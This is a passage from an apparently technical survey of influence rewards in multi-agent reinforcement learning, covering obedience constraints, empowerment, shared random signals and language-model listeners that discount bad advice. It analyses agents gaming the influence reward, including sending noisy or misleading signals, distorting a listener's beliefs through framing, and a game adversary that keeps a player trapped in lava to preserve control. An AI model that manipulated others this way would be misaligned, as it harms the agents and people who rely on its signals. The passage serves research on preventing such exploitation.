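Lin and colleagues take the selective listening that Jaques and colleagues reported as a sign that the influence reward lacks an obedience constraint, and they add one to a learning algorithm. Applying the constraint is harder with learning agents than in the textbook version. An untrained influencer sends mostly random signals, which can leave both agents stuck in the babbling equilibrium. This is more likely when a signal recommends one exact action, because the listener can only follow it completely or disregard it.

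Lin and colleagues therefore let signals carry information of any kind and compare the listener's *responses* to them:

The requirement that the listener benefits can be written as Σ d(x) φ(m | x, o) Σ [π(a | o, m) − π(a | o, m′)] W(x, a) ≥ 0, for every pair of signals m and m′. The outer sum is over states x and the inner sum is over the listener's actions a. Here d(x) is how often state x occurs, φ(m | x, o) is the probability that the speaker sends m when the state is x and the listener observes o, π is the listener's policy, and W(x, a) is the listener's expected return from taking action a in state x. Under this constraint, a listener who receives m does at least as well on average by responding to m as by acting as if it had received m′.

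The outer sum runs over situations and the inner one over actions. d(x) is how often situation x comes up under the agents' current policies, o is what the listener sees, π is the listener's policy, and W(x, a) is its expected total future reward after taking action a in situation x. In the situations where the influencer sends m, the listener's usual response to m must do at least as well as its response to m′ would have.

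This comparison covers only responses that some signal produces. If the listener in the apple example went to the patch after both red and blue, its two responses would be identical and the constraint would hold, even though the listener would earn only 0.1 on average. The listener's own learning would have to correct that.

The algorithm then maximizes the influencer's own reward subject to these constraints. At each update, it adjusts the influencer's network to raise this reward and adds a correction, multiplied by a weight λ that the designer sets, to reduce each constraint violation. It estimates the violations from sampled episodes, using randomly drawn alternative signals and a second network that predicts the listener's future reward.

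Because λ is finite, a large enough reward can outweigh the constraint. If an influencer in the apple example earned influence reward at weight β and the listener kept following its signals, λ would have to be at least β ln 4, or about 1.386β, to keep the influencer from going past the noise-mixed signal. With λ equal to β, the influencer would send red in 27% of rounds, and the listener would earn 0.83, less than the 0.9 it gets without signals.

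Lin and colleagues tested five algorithms on the recommendation letters, with at least 15 random seeds each, and included the failed runs. The two algorithms without constraints ended with the company ignoring the letters, which gives both sides a reward of 0. DIAL, an earlier method that trains the sender only on the receiver's reward, led to honest letters and a reward of 1/3 for each side. Both algorithms with obedience constraints reached the professor's best outcome, nearly 2/3 for the professor and nearly 0 for the company.

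The constraint therefore made communication possible, but almost all of the benefit went to the influencer, and the company did about as well as it would have without any letters. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their receiver is at a disadvantage, because it will follow advice that improves its expected reward only slightly.

To protect it further, they require the left side of the inequality, summed over all pairs of signals, to be at least some positive number, called the margin. They measure honesty as the difference between how often the professor sends a given signal for strong students and for weak ones. Honesty rose with both the margin and λ, and leveled off once λ passed about 3.75 or the margin passed about 0.15.

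The right margin depends on the task. In the apple example, blue contributes 0.8 to the total even when the signal is mixed with noise, because staying after blue is always right. A margin below 0.8 on the total would therefore not discourage the noise. A margin on red alone works better. Setting it at 0.05 would limit false reds to 1 in 18 apple-free rounds and guarantee the listener a gain of 0.05. No signal could meet a margin above 0.1, because the information is worth only 0.1.

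Their second test has a series of linked decisions. A listener moves around a small grid, collecting green apples that it cannot see. The influencer sees both green and red apples and earns a reward only when the listener reaches a red one. Each agent also loses reward at every step according to its distance from its preferred apple. On grids of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 squares, Lin and colleagues found it essential that the influencer's updates account for how the listener's policy responds to signals. On the smaller grid, the influencer earned less reward as the listener saw more for itself.

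### Tolerating small violations

A designer may not know the listener's beliefs exactly, so a signal designed to meet the constraint may slightly violate it. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) call a recommendation ε-obedient if the left side of the constraint is at least −ε, for some small positive ε. They study senders that choose both a signaling policy and a *framing*, such as an advertising slogan, that shifts the listener's beliefs before any signal arrives. A language model estimates the shift, and if the estimate is slightly wrong, the signals become ε-obedient rather than fully obedient.

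With ε = 0.02 in the apple example, the influencer could send a false red in 13.3% of apple-free rounds, and a listener that followed the signal would earn 0.88. The listener loses at most ε compared with no signal here because only one signal changes what it does. The losses add up when there are many recommended actions. With 11 actions, ten of them can each lower the listener's reward by ε, for a total loss of 0.2.

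Dütting and colleagues show that when the sender optimizes its framing and signals together, a small error ε lowers its payoff by an amount roughly proportional to ε. Making the signals fully obedient lowers the payoff by a further amount of the same order. When errors are small, a designer who wants to protect the listener can therefore require full obedience without reducing the sender's payoff much.

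### Rewarding the influencer for the listener's results

A gain-based reward gives the influencer a reason to do more than the minimum. If it replaces the influence reward, any positive weight on it favors honesty in the apple example. If a designer keeps both, the weight on the gain must be at least 2.197 times the influence weight to favor honesty. A shared task reward has the same threshold, because the 0.9 that the listener receives without a signal is a constant and doesn't change which signal gives the highest reward.

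PIMAEX, the method that Kölle and colleagues propose, comes close to this. Its reward for influencer j is

r = Σ [ w₁ × PI + w₂ × PI × rₖ + w₃ × VI ], with the sum running over every other agent k.

PI is the influence on the listener's policy, rₖ is the listener's reward, VI is the change in its expected future reward, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights.

With a divergence such as KL, PI cannot be negative, so the second term lowers the influencer's reward only if rₖ is negative. In the apple example rₖ is never below 0, so even harmful influence earns something. Subtracting from rₖ the 0.9 that the listener would earn without a signal makes the term negative when influence leaves the listener worse off. With a listener that follows signals 95% of the time, the influencer would then earn an average of 0.13 from honest signals, −0.11 from always signaling blue, and −1.06 from choosing signals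 by coin flip.

Kölle and colleagues tested each term in a game where agents choose between consuming and exploring. Every 2,000 successful explorations raise each agent's output by one item per ten steps. Success is certain only if at least two agents explore together.

Agents earned the most with the second term but explored less than with plain influence. With this term, two of the four agents did most of the exploring while the others mostly consumed, probably because the term rewards the listener's immediate result. Apart from the curiosity bonus, a listener that explores has no reward to share, while one that consumes has a reward of 1. No version of the method produced coordinated exploration by more than two agents at once.

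The third term compares the listener's expected future reward after the actual signal with its average expectation after the other signals, so it can favor reassuring signals over useful ones. In a single round of the apple example with honest signals, the listener expects 1 after either color, so the term is 0. With the noise-mixed signal, the listener expects 0.5 after red and 1 after blue, so the influencer gets 0.5 for blue and −0.5 for red. Blue is more common, so the average is 0.3. The influencer would gain by sending blue even when there was an apple.

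Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, also use teammates' value estimates. They criticize Jaques and colleagues for rewarding influence without regard to its quality, and train the influencer to minimize

F = average of ‖Q − y‖².

Q is the teammates' estimated future reward, recalculated as if the influencer had repeatedly taken a given action in its current situation. The target y is the reward the teammates receive plus the discounted value of the next situation.

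Fayad and Ibrahim intend F to measure how far teammates are from reaching their goals, but it does not penalize harm as such, because the squared gap is the same whether teammates do better or worse than estimated. If an estimate is 8 and its target is 11, the penalty is 9, although the teammate's prospects have improved. A teammate that the influencer has pinned in a corner, with an estimate and a target of 0, adds no penalty. In the apple example, the estimates come from networks that see every agent's observations and actions. Once these networks had learned to predict the listener's reward, honest signals and coin flips would both score 0.

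The method also performed well on cooperative tasks when Fayad and Ibrahim combined it with a bonus for unfamiliar team behavior. In a version of the secret-room maze, agents succeeded 68% of the time after 20,000 updates, compared with 46% for EITI, 34% for EDTI and 25% for the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had found the reverse order for EITI and EDTI in this maze, so the ranking of older methods seems to depend on who runs them. In a task where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, removing F raised collisions from 0.185 to 0.375 per episode. The agents share a goal in both tasks, so these results don't show whether F protects a listener whose interests differ from the influencer's.

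### Increasing the listener's control over its future

Shah and colleagues study altruistic agents that increase another agent's empowerment, meaning its control over its own future. The empowerment calculation treats the influencer's actions as interference, so erratic behavior by the influencer tends to reduce the listener's control.

In the doorway example, random behavior by the influencer raises the influence reward but lowers the listener's empowerment. Empowerment is defined over plans that an agent fixes in advance, so suppose the listener commits to a door before the influencer moves. If the influencer always takes the left door, the listener can either cross on the right or collide on the left, and its empowerment is 0.693. If the influencer picks a door at random, either choice leads to a collision half the time, and empowerment falls to 0.347. The same change raises the influence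 reward from 0 to 0.693 for a listener that sees the influencer's move and avoids it.

However, empowerment does not measure whether the listener is better off. It counts the outcomes the listener can bring about, whether good or bad, so it would also be 0.693 if the influencer stayed away from both doors.

For signals, the result depends on which outcomes the designer measures. In the apple example, the listener can always go or stay, so its control over its position is 0.693 whatever the influencer signals. Its control over whether it makes the right choice is 0.693 with honest signals, 0.555 with the noise-mixed signal, and 0.368 with a coin flip or no signal. The second measure ranks honest signals first, but it still credits the influencer for the noise-mixed signal, which adds nothing to the listener's reward.

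Shah and colleagues tested the idea without any task reward. In one system, an elastic tendon connected two motorized pendulums. When each maximized its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one back. When the right pendulum maximized the left one's empowerment, the left one reached the upright position over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not get there alone.

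In a simulated flock of 100 agents, all but the leader maximized the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved in the opposite direction from the others, which aligned with one another. The others gave up their own freedom of direction, so a designer has to decide whose control matters and what the other agents should be allowed to lose.

### Training the listener to discount bad advice

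The remaining approach changes the listener instead of the influencer. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) trains language models to use good suggestions from another model and resist bad ones as they solve problems in conversation.

In one task, a group must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the right choice is U and 9. A partner suggests turning over 8 as well, which sounds reasonable, but the 8 card cannot disprove the rule. A listener that goes along with suggestions too easily would turn over the wrong cards.

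The listener trains on

task reward − λ₁ D( π(· | s, m) ‖ π₀(· | s, m) ) − λ₂ D( π(· | s, m) ‖ π(· | s′, m) ),

where s is the conversation so far, m is the suggestion and D is the KL divergence. The first penalty keeps the model close to a reference model π₀. The second compares its response with the response it would give in s′, the same conversation with an added instruction that the suggestion will definitely not help. This is similar to the influence reward with its sign reversed, because the listener now loses reward when the suggestion changes its behavior.

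The penalty applies to good and bad suggestions alike, but task reward separates them because a change in behavior has to improve the result enough to justify the penalty. In the apple example, suppose that λ₂ is 0.2, the first penalty has no effect, and a listener told that red means nothing would go to the patch 5% of the time after red. If red is always honest, the listener's best policy is to follow it 89% of the time. The listener follows red at least half the time only if red is right at least 79% of the time. The influencer can therefore send a false red in at most about one in 35 apple-free rounds before the listener ignores most red signals. Without the penalty, the limit would be one in nine. When the signals are honest, the penalty makes the listener lose about 0.01 per round in missed apples.

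Nath and Krishnaswamy trained an 8-billion-parameter model and paired it with a fixed adviser, GPT-4o, in 100 conversations of 15 turns for each task. In the Weights Task, the group works out the weights of colored blocks with a balance scale. The task's score reflects how many of 37 possible facts the group agrees on, adjusted for correctness. The card task has an accuracy score between 0 and 1.

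| Training method | Weights Task | Card task |
|---|---|---|
| With the added penalty | 14.06 | 0.88 |
| DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses | 9.56 | 0.82 |
| PPO, the algorithm that the method extends | 7.37 | 0.81 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 |

The gain over PPO is large on the first task and modest on the second. In a separate test on the card task, a penalty strength of λ₂ = 0.2 worked best. At 0.01 the model did not learn to tell helpful suggestions from misleading ones, and at 1.0 it gave up too much task reward for consistency. The scores measure finished tasks with one adviser, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from rejecting bad advice. Nath and Krishnaswamy call for tests with more varied advisers, including people.

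### Costs of protecting the listener

One disadvantage of obedience constraints and gain-based rewards is that they need access to the listener's reward, which the influence reward does not. The method of Lin and colleagues needs the listener's policy, its observations and estimates of its future reward. They argue that this is acceptable because training often takes place in a simulator that has this information, and the influencer can act alone afterwards. But an influencer trained with a stand-in listener may later meet real listeners with different rewards, and signals that satisfied the obedience constraints in training may not satisfy them for those listeners.

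The designer also has to choose a no-signal baseline, and the fair one is the best the listener could do without the signal, which takes a separate estimate. Using whatever the listener would do if the signals stopped can overstate the benefit, because a listener that has come to rely on the signals may do badly without them. If the listener in the apple example had forgotten that staying is usually right and chose at random, it would earn 0.5 without a signal. The noise-mixed signal would then appear to add 0.4 when it adds nothing, and the influencer would be rewarded for the listener's dependence.

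The period over which the designer measures benefit matters too. In the recommendation game, Lin and colleagues note that the company might refuse to hire anyone, even when the letters meet the constraint, to push the professor toward more honest letters later. This refusal looks like a mistake if benefit is measured one decision at a time, but it could be the company's best protection over a longer period.

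Measuring the listener's reward accurately protects the listener only if that reward reflects its real interests. Suppose each trip to the apple patch costs the listener 0.2 in wear and tear that its reward leaves out. The noise-mixed signal sends it there in 20% of rounds, so the signal's true value to the listener is −0.04, yet the obedience constraint still allows the signal. Nath and Krishnaswamy found a related problem in early experiments, where rewarding models for agreeing with one another often made their answers less accurate.

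The listener's beliefs can also be wrong, and the influencer may be able to change them. Dütting and colleagues apply the obedience constraint to the listener's beliefs, which framing can distort. If an influencer convinced the listener that apples appear in 20% of rounds instead of 10%, the constraint would allow a false red in one apple-free round in four. The listener would expect to earn as much by following as by always staying, but it would actually earn 0.775 by following and 0.9 by always staying. A listener that keeps learning from its actual rewards could eventually correct the belief.

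## When following an arbitrary signal helps

In the apple example, a coin flip is useless to the listener because the listener's best action depends on the apple, and the coin is unrelated to it. In many tasks, though, the best action depends on what another agent is about to do. A signal that carries no information about the surroundings can then be worth following, provided the other agents follow it too.

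### Correlated equilibrium

The standard example is a traffic light where two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who crosses safely gets 1 point, one who waits gets 0, and each driver in a collision loses 10. Without a light, if both behave alike, the only stable pattern is for each to go one time in 11, and each then averages 0. With a light that is green for each road half of the time, each averages 0.5. The color is unrelated to who is in more of a hurry, but each driver still does best by obeying it. On green, the other driver has stopped, so going earns 1 and waiting earns 0. On red, going would cause a collision.

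Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, an idea that goes back to Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. The formal definition in Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, has chance pick a combination of actions and suggest to each player its own part. The suggestions form an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from them while the others comply:

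Σ p(a, c) [u(a, c) − u(a′, c)] ≥ 0, for every suggested action a and every alternative a′.

The sum runs over the other players' actions c, p(a, c) is the probability that chance picks a and c together, and u is the player's reward. This has the same form as the obedience constraint, except that the other players' actions replace the situation the listener cannot see.

Some random signals fail the condition even though everyone would gain on average if all complied. In the prisoner's dilemma that Aumann uses, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector earns 6 while the other player gets 0. If a coin flip determined who defects and both players complied, each would earn 3 on average. But the player who is supposed to cooperate would get 1 by defecting instead of 0, and so has no reason to comply.

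It also matters what the players know about the signal. In Aumann's version of the game of Chicken, two players who both yield earn 6 each, and two who both push ahead earn 0. If only one pushes, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. Chance picks one of these three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first pushes, or only the second pushes. Each player is privately told its own part. A player told to yield expects the other to yield half of the time, so yielding earns 4 on average and pushing earns 3.5. Each player earns 5 on average, compared with 4.67 if they randomize independently. The players have to know the rule that generates the suggestions, but the arrangement would collapse if a player could see that both had been told to yield, because it would then push to earn 7 instead of 6.

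People seem to apply something like this condition. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews laboratory experiments in which a mediator recommends actions. In one game of Chicken, players followed about 75% of the recommendations that met the condition and 53% of those that did not.

### Two agents that must differ

A simpler game shows how the influence reward treats a useful convention. Two agents each pick one of two actions. Each earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. The influencer moves first, and the listener may or may not see its move.

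| How the agents choose | Reward for each | Expected influence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both at random, independently | 0.5 | 0 |
| Influencer flips a coin in view, listener does the opposite | 1 | 0.693 |
| Influencer picks the first action 90% of the time in view, listener does the opposite | 1 | 0.325 |
| Influencer always picks the first action, listener always the second | 1 | 0 |

The listener is right to respond to the coin, because doing so doubles its reward compared with independent choices. But fixed roles give the same task reward and no influence reward, so the bonus rewards the influencer for randomness that adds nothing to the task. Weighting the bonus against task reward does not help here. Using the coin doesn't reduce the influencer's task reward, so any positive influence weight makes the coin its best choice. In the apple example, by contrast, honest signaling remained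 the best choice as long as the influence weight stayed below 0.455 times the task weight.

Choosing moves by coin flip lowers the task reward once the listener can miss a move. If the listener misses one move in ten and then has to guess, each agent earns 0.95 instead of 1. Even if the listener assumed the more usual action whenever it missed a move, an influencer with a task weight of 1 and an influence weight of only 0.1 would still do best to pick its less usual action about a quarter of the time.

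Variation is worth tracking when the influencer has a reason for it. In the doorway example, the listener earns 1 for a safe crossing, or 0.9 if it waits to see which door the influencer takes. Suppose the influencer normally goes left but on a fifth of crossings carries a load that fits only through the right door. A listener that never looks earns 0.8 on average, so it does better by waiting. The influence reward is 0.500, and all of it comes from information the listener needs.

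### Giving agents a shared random signal

A designer can also supply the arbitrary signal directly, without rewarding any agent for producing it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a limit on agents that act separately. Two drivers who choose independently cannot ensure that exactly one of them goes every time while each goes half of the time. If each goes with probability q, exactly one goes with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. If both see the same random signal, they can learn which of them goes for each value of it. Chen and colleagues prove that a team with a suitable shared signal can reproduce any joint behavior that a central controller could.

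The SIC method draws a random vector at the start of each episode and gives it to every agent. The vector carries no information about the state of the game, so agents might learn to ignore it. To prevent this, SIC adds a training term that rewards mutual information between the vector and the team's joint action. An extra network reconstructs the vector from the state and the agents' internal activity, and training penalizes its error.

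Chen and colleagues first tested SIC in a version of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Each teammate chooses "access" or "yield", and the two choices together determine the team's move. Two yields make rock, one access makes paper or scissors depending on who chose it, and two accesses make a fourth move called "well", which beats only paper and loses to rock and scissors. The best strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each and never play "well". After training, the possible signals had split into three zones of roughly equal probability, one each for rock, paper and scissors.

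Randomness helps here because an opponent can beat any fixed move. The teammates also have to randomize jointly. If they randomize separately, they sometimes both choose access, and the best average result they can guarantee is a loss of about 0.048 per round, counting a win as 1 and a defeat as −1. A shared signal lets them guarantee an average of 0. In the experiments, teams trained with SIC beat teams of independent learners head-to-head.

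An influence reward would favor a worse way of randomizing in this game. If one teammate could watch the other, the best strategy would give the teammate who moved first an expected influence reward of 0.174. A team that never played rock and chose between paper and scissors by coin flip would raise that reward to 0.693, but would lose half a point per round on average to an opponent that always played scissors.

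The benefit was less clear in a chase game where slow predators score by colliding with faster prey. With four agents on each side and prey trained with MADDPG, a standard method that SIC extends, predators scored 42.2 ± 4.7 with SIC, 41.3 ± 3.9 with MADDPG, and 39.6 ± 6.6 with SIC minus its mutual information term. These differences are small relative to the reported spread. A separate set of 10,000 games with two agents on each side gives stronger evidence of a benefit, though every game started from the same layout. There were 3,806 collisions when SIC controlled the predators, 2,041 when it controlled the prey, and 3,068 when MADDPG controlled both.

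The mutual information term can also make a team vary its behavior when it doesn't need to. If the two-action game paid each agent 1 when the first agent goes left and the second goes right, and 0.9 for the reverse, the team would do best by always using the first arrangement. With a mutual information weight of 0.1, agents that follow their signal exactly would use the worse one 27% of the time. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that SIC settled on inferior targets more often than their own method, PMIC.

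Agents can also learn to follow an arbitrary signal without a bonus for doing so. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated a fishery with up to 64 agents. Each agent saw only its own last effort and reward, plus a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, and was rewarded only for its catch. In one run with four agents and four signal values, two agents fished on the first and third values and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. The signal raised the group's total reward by 258% on average across many levels of scarcity and group sizes, with eight runs per setting.

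Danassis and colleagues also measured how strongly the signal affected the agents' actions, using a score based on mutual information. Among settings where the fish stock survived, the effect was strongest when fish were scarce and fell as they became plentiful, when the signal also added little to the group's reward. The signal's influence was thus stronger when agents had more need to coordinate, as the argument for selective listeners predicts. The approach still depends on the learning algorithm, since agents trained with a different one, DDPG, never found a sustainable policy, with or without the signal.

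An influencer that follows a cycling signal would also earn no influence reward if the listener could see the signal, because the influencer's actions would be fully predictable. The agents in the fishery shared the resource by taking turns, and an influence reward would have encouraged them to break the schedule.

### Maximizing mutual information between agents

The best evidence that rewarding dependence itself can help comes from *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (Cuervo and Alzate, 2020). Its ten agents played a game much like *Harvest*, except that an agent's beam removed another agent from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Each agent learned from its own apples and from an estimate, weighted at 0.1, of the mutual information between its action probabilities and what nearby agents did next. The comparison agents used the same algorithm with this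 weight set to zero. Each group had 30 runs of 10 million steps.

| Measure at the end of training | With mutual information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average apples per agent | 293.4 | 211.8 |
| Equality of rewards (1 = all equal) | 0.953 | 0.746 |
| Share of time agents were in play | 0.816 | 0.509 |

The gain in apples is several times the spread between runs. Equality rose too, so the extra apples did not come from driving some agents out. For most of training, the agents did not earn their reward by becoming more erratic. Estimated mutual information peaked at about 0.10 after 3 million steps and then fell along with the randomness of their policies, while the harvest kept growing.

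It is less clear why the term helped. Cuervo and Alzate note that maximizing mutual information also encourages unpredictable actions, and so exploration. They suggest that this exploration could explain why the agents with the term learned more slowly at first. It might also account for part of their later gain. Both groups had a small entropy bonus, but no group had a larger bonus without the mutual information term. Cuervo and Alzate also report a cooperation score of 14.5 against 3.0, but that score multiplies apples by mutual information, which one group was directly rewarded for raising. The study tested one game and one weight, so it cannot show how large the weight must be before the term favors noise.

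### Rewarding agents for being influenced

*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) rewards both sides of the relationship. Its agents move around a circle and sense only whether they are touching something, which may be the other agent, a fixed object or the other agent's "shadow", a point at a set distance from it. Both agents feel the same contact only when they touch each other.

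An agent's influence reward grows when its movements become more informative about the contacts it senses next, and its *impressionability* reward grows when the contacts it senses become more informative about its next movements. Both rewards depend on the change in mutual information over a window of recent behavior, so an agent gets no reward for repeating an established pattern. With both rewards and no task, the agents spent more time interacting with each other than with the fixed objects or the shadows. Agents with only a curiosity reward showed no such preference. Removing the impressionability reward did not change the result, because an agent close enough to influence the other was also easily influenced by it.

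The social rewards mattered in a task where only the first of two agents received a task reward. At the start of each episode, the first agent learned which half of the circle the second should be in. It earned 1 per step when the second agent was there and lost 1 otherwise. Without the social rewards, the second agent did not cooperate. With both social rewards, the first agent could guide it to the correct half, and performance was worse with the influence reward alone. Fernando and colleagues present these results as learning curves over five runs.

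The second agent in this task helps the first because it earns a bonus for being led, and it would earn the same bonus for being led somewhere harmful. Impressionability removes the protection of selective listening, much as the listener's bonus in the apple example made more noise acceptable. This design may suit a learner with a trustworthy teacher, the kind of asymmetric pairing in which Fernando and colleagues say impressionability is useful, but it offers no way to tell a trustworthy teacher from any other influencer.

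### Telling a convention from gaming

These cases differ in whether the listener would still follow the signal if it knew the rule that produces it and counted only its own task reward. They also differ in whether a fixed convention, with no signal to watch, would work as well.

| Source of the behavior | Would an informed listener follow it? | Would a fixed convention do as well? | Mutual information between the agents' actions |
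|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip in the apple example | No | Yes, always staying is better | 0.693 |
| Coin in the prisoner's dilemma | No | Only in total, because one player would always earn 6 and the other 0 | 0.693 |
| Coin in the two-action game | Yes | Yes, fixed roles earn 1 each | 0.693 |
| Traffic light | Yes | Only in total, because one road would always wait | 0.693 |
| Shared signal in rock-paper-scissors | Yes | No, an opponent could exploit it | 0.174 |

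The last column gives the value when the agents follow the signal. The mutual information is the same for a traffic light as for a coin that misleads the listener, and it is lowest in the one case where randomness is essential. Both questions are needed because, in the apple example, an informed listener has no reason to reject the noise-mixed signal but would earn as much by always staying.

A designer could test both questions on a trained system. Freezing the influencer while the listener keeps learning from task reward would show whether the listener keeps responding to it. Replacing the influencer's choices with a constant action or a fixed schedule, then retraining the listener, would show whether the variation in those choices helped.

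Fixed roles have a weakness when agents change partners. If half the agents in a population have learned to take the first action and half the second, two strangers in the two-action game will clash half the time and earn 0.5 on average. A listener that watches the other agent's move and takes the other action earns 1 with any partner that moves first. The listener therefore has good reason to keep watching, but the influencer can give it the same benefit by making the same visible move every time.

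## Whether trained agents exploit the reward in practice

In theory, an agent rewarded for influence can increase its reward by adding noise to its signals or occasionally threatening its neighbors. Experiments are needed to tell whether trained agents do this, but most of the relevant ones were designed to show that influence rewards help. They report gains but measured little that would have revealed noise.

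### The scores in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues report the group's total reward over the last 50 agent steps. Their ordinary agents learn from task reward alone, using a standard algorithm called A3C.

| Agents | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
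| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence agents beat the ordinary agents, by 21% to 340%. Jaques and colleagues write that influence agents also beat agents trained with a penalty for unequal rewards, but no single version does so in both games.

The table of final scores overstates what the influence reward contributed. The influence agents also had features that ordinary agents lacked, such as a view of the others' actions or a network that predicts them. Agents with these features but no influence reward also outperformed ordinary agents, though not by as much as agents with the reward. These comparison agents appear in the learning curves but not in the table.

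The scores also come from the best setting in a random search, with five seeds per setting, and picking the best of many results tends to overstate how good it is. If 20 equally good settings differed only by chance, the best five-seed average would typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value, or about 2.5 with 100 settings. Jaques and colleagues searched equally hard over the settings that all agents share, but the influence agents had extra settings to tune, such as the influence weight and its schedule. Still, the advantage of these agents held up across the five best settings for each experiment, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain all of it.

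The paper drops the *Harvest* seeds in which one agent never learned to collect apples, which is a more serious limit for the question of noise. An idle agent inflates the group's score, but an agent might also fail to collect apples because others keep driving it off, and an influence reward could encourage that. The paper does not report how many seeds were dropped, so readers cannot tell whether they were more common with the reward.

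Even an unbiased score would reveal little about noise. In the apple example, a listener whose influencer sends a false red in one apple-free round out of 18 earns 0.95, compared with 0.90 for no signal and 1.00 for honest signals. An experimenter who compared rewards with and without the channel would see a gain of 0.05 but would not know that noise had reduced the listener's reward by the same amount. The positive correlation between influence and the listener's reward does not reveal this loss either.

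### What the influencers did

Jaques and colleagues also examined the agents' behavior in high-scoring runs. In one *Cleanup* run with a single influencer, the other agents kept moving around at random while they waited for apples to grow. The influencer crossed the map only to go after an apple and otherwise stood still, so the others could tell from its movements when an apple had appeared outside their view.

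The influencer stayed still while it waited, which is the opposite of erratic behavior. Moving randomly would have had almost no downside for it, so its stillness is mild evidence that the listeners did not respond to uninformative movements. But this is one case from a high-scoring model, where noise is least likely to appear. Jaques and colleagues observed a similar effect in *Harvest*, and they did not report how often influencers in weaker runs moved erratically.

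The box experiment shows the reward's effect most clearly. After training, the free agent released the trapped one in 88% of runs with the reward and in none without it. But the free agent had no harmful way to have a large effect, because its only special action was a helpful one. Helping also left the influencer with no fewer apples, because the apples outside the box never ran out. In *Harvest*, the freed agent would have taken apples from the influencer.

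Jaques and colleagues did not run the reverse experiment, in which both agents start free and the influencer has an action that shuts the other in. Suppose a free agent heads for the apples 85% of the time and makes each of three other moves 5% of the time, while a trapped agent makes all four moves equally often. If the influencer uses its special action one time in ten and the other agent's behavior changes at once, opening the box earns an influence reward of 0.628. Shutting it earns slightly more, 0.667, because a trapped agent often makes moves that a free one rarely makes. With these numbers, only the task reward could steer the influencer away from trapping, and it would not do so if apples were unlimited.

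### A test without tuning

Heemskerk's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested intrinsic rewards in the same two games. It combined curiosity with empowerment, the family of rewards that includes the influence reward, and trained several types of model with and without the bonuses. It used PPO, a different learning algorithm from the original work's. It found no conclusive evidence that the bonuses changed the results, and PPO did not succeed in *Harvest* at all.

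Heemskerk did not tune the training settings and limits both findings to that case. The result is therefore weak evidence against influence rewards, because adding a bonus to an algorithm that cannot learn a game does not fairly test the bonus. It does suggest that the benefit depends on finding the right settings, which fits the wide spread of best influence weights in the original search. It provides no evidence about noise, because the influence reward could have changed nothing either because listeners ignored useless signals or because the agents never learned to influence anyone.

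### Control over a video-game player

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018), on a video-game adversary, gives a more complicated account than the summary by Jaques and colleagues, who describe its agents as simply staying near the player.

Its subject is a computer-controlled adversary in a turn-based dungeon game. The adversary does not learn, but looks three steps ahead and picks the action with the highest weighted sum of three quantities: its own empowerment (weight 0.5), the player's empowerment (weight −0.5) and *transfer empowerment* (weight 0.1). Transfer empowerment is the greatest mutual information the adversary could achieve between its actions and what the player will observe.

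Guckelsberger and colleagues say that an adversary guided by transfer empowerment alone "would move closer to the player". They infer this from a map of how transfer empowerment varies over the level, and none of the scenarios they describe used it alone. The adversary would move closer because the player can see the position of any character within three cells. An adversary can therefore exert pointless influence, without harm or deception, by moving around inside that range, which changes the player's observations even if the player never reacts.

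Transfer empowerment is also higher in places from which the adversary can do damage. In one level, floor triggers fired turrets at the player from a distance, and transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers. The adversary used them to shoot the player. This does not show what a reward for influence would cause by itself, because the adversary was also trying to reduce the player's empowerment, an objective that rewards harm directly.

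In one scenario, the adversary could heal the player. It pushed the player into lava, then healed it just enough to keep it alive but too weak to get out. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that a living player left the adversary something to control. When they reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, the adversary let the player die. An influence reward similarly depends on its target, since the influencer earns nothing from a listener that can no longer act.

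Transfer empowerment measures what the adversary could do, while the influence reward depends on what it does. If the player would notice whether it was hit, an adversary beside a trigger has a transfer empowerment of at least 0.693 without ever firing. To earn the influence reward, it would have to fire unpredictably. The likely failure of transfer empowerment is therefore crowding and lurking, while that of the influence reward is erratic action. The researchers describe chosen scenarios without counting outcomes, so the study shows what can happen but not how often.

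### Telling a used message from a correlated one

Lowe and colleagues separate two conditions to find out whether a listener uses a message. A sender shows *positive signaling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A listener shows *positive listening* if messages change its behavior. Either condition can hold without the other.

To test for listening, they keep the listener's situation fixed, give the listener each possible message in turn and record the probabilities of its actions. They then calculate the mutual information between message and action within that game and average the result over 1,000 games. They call this measure the causal influence of communication.

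In their published figures, a message with no effect scores the logarithm of the number of possible messages, so only the amount above that value indicates listening.

| Actions per player | Score if messages have no effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.408 |
| 4 | 1.792 | 1.797 |
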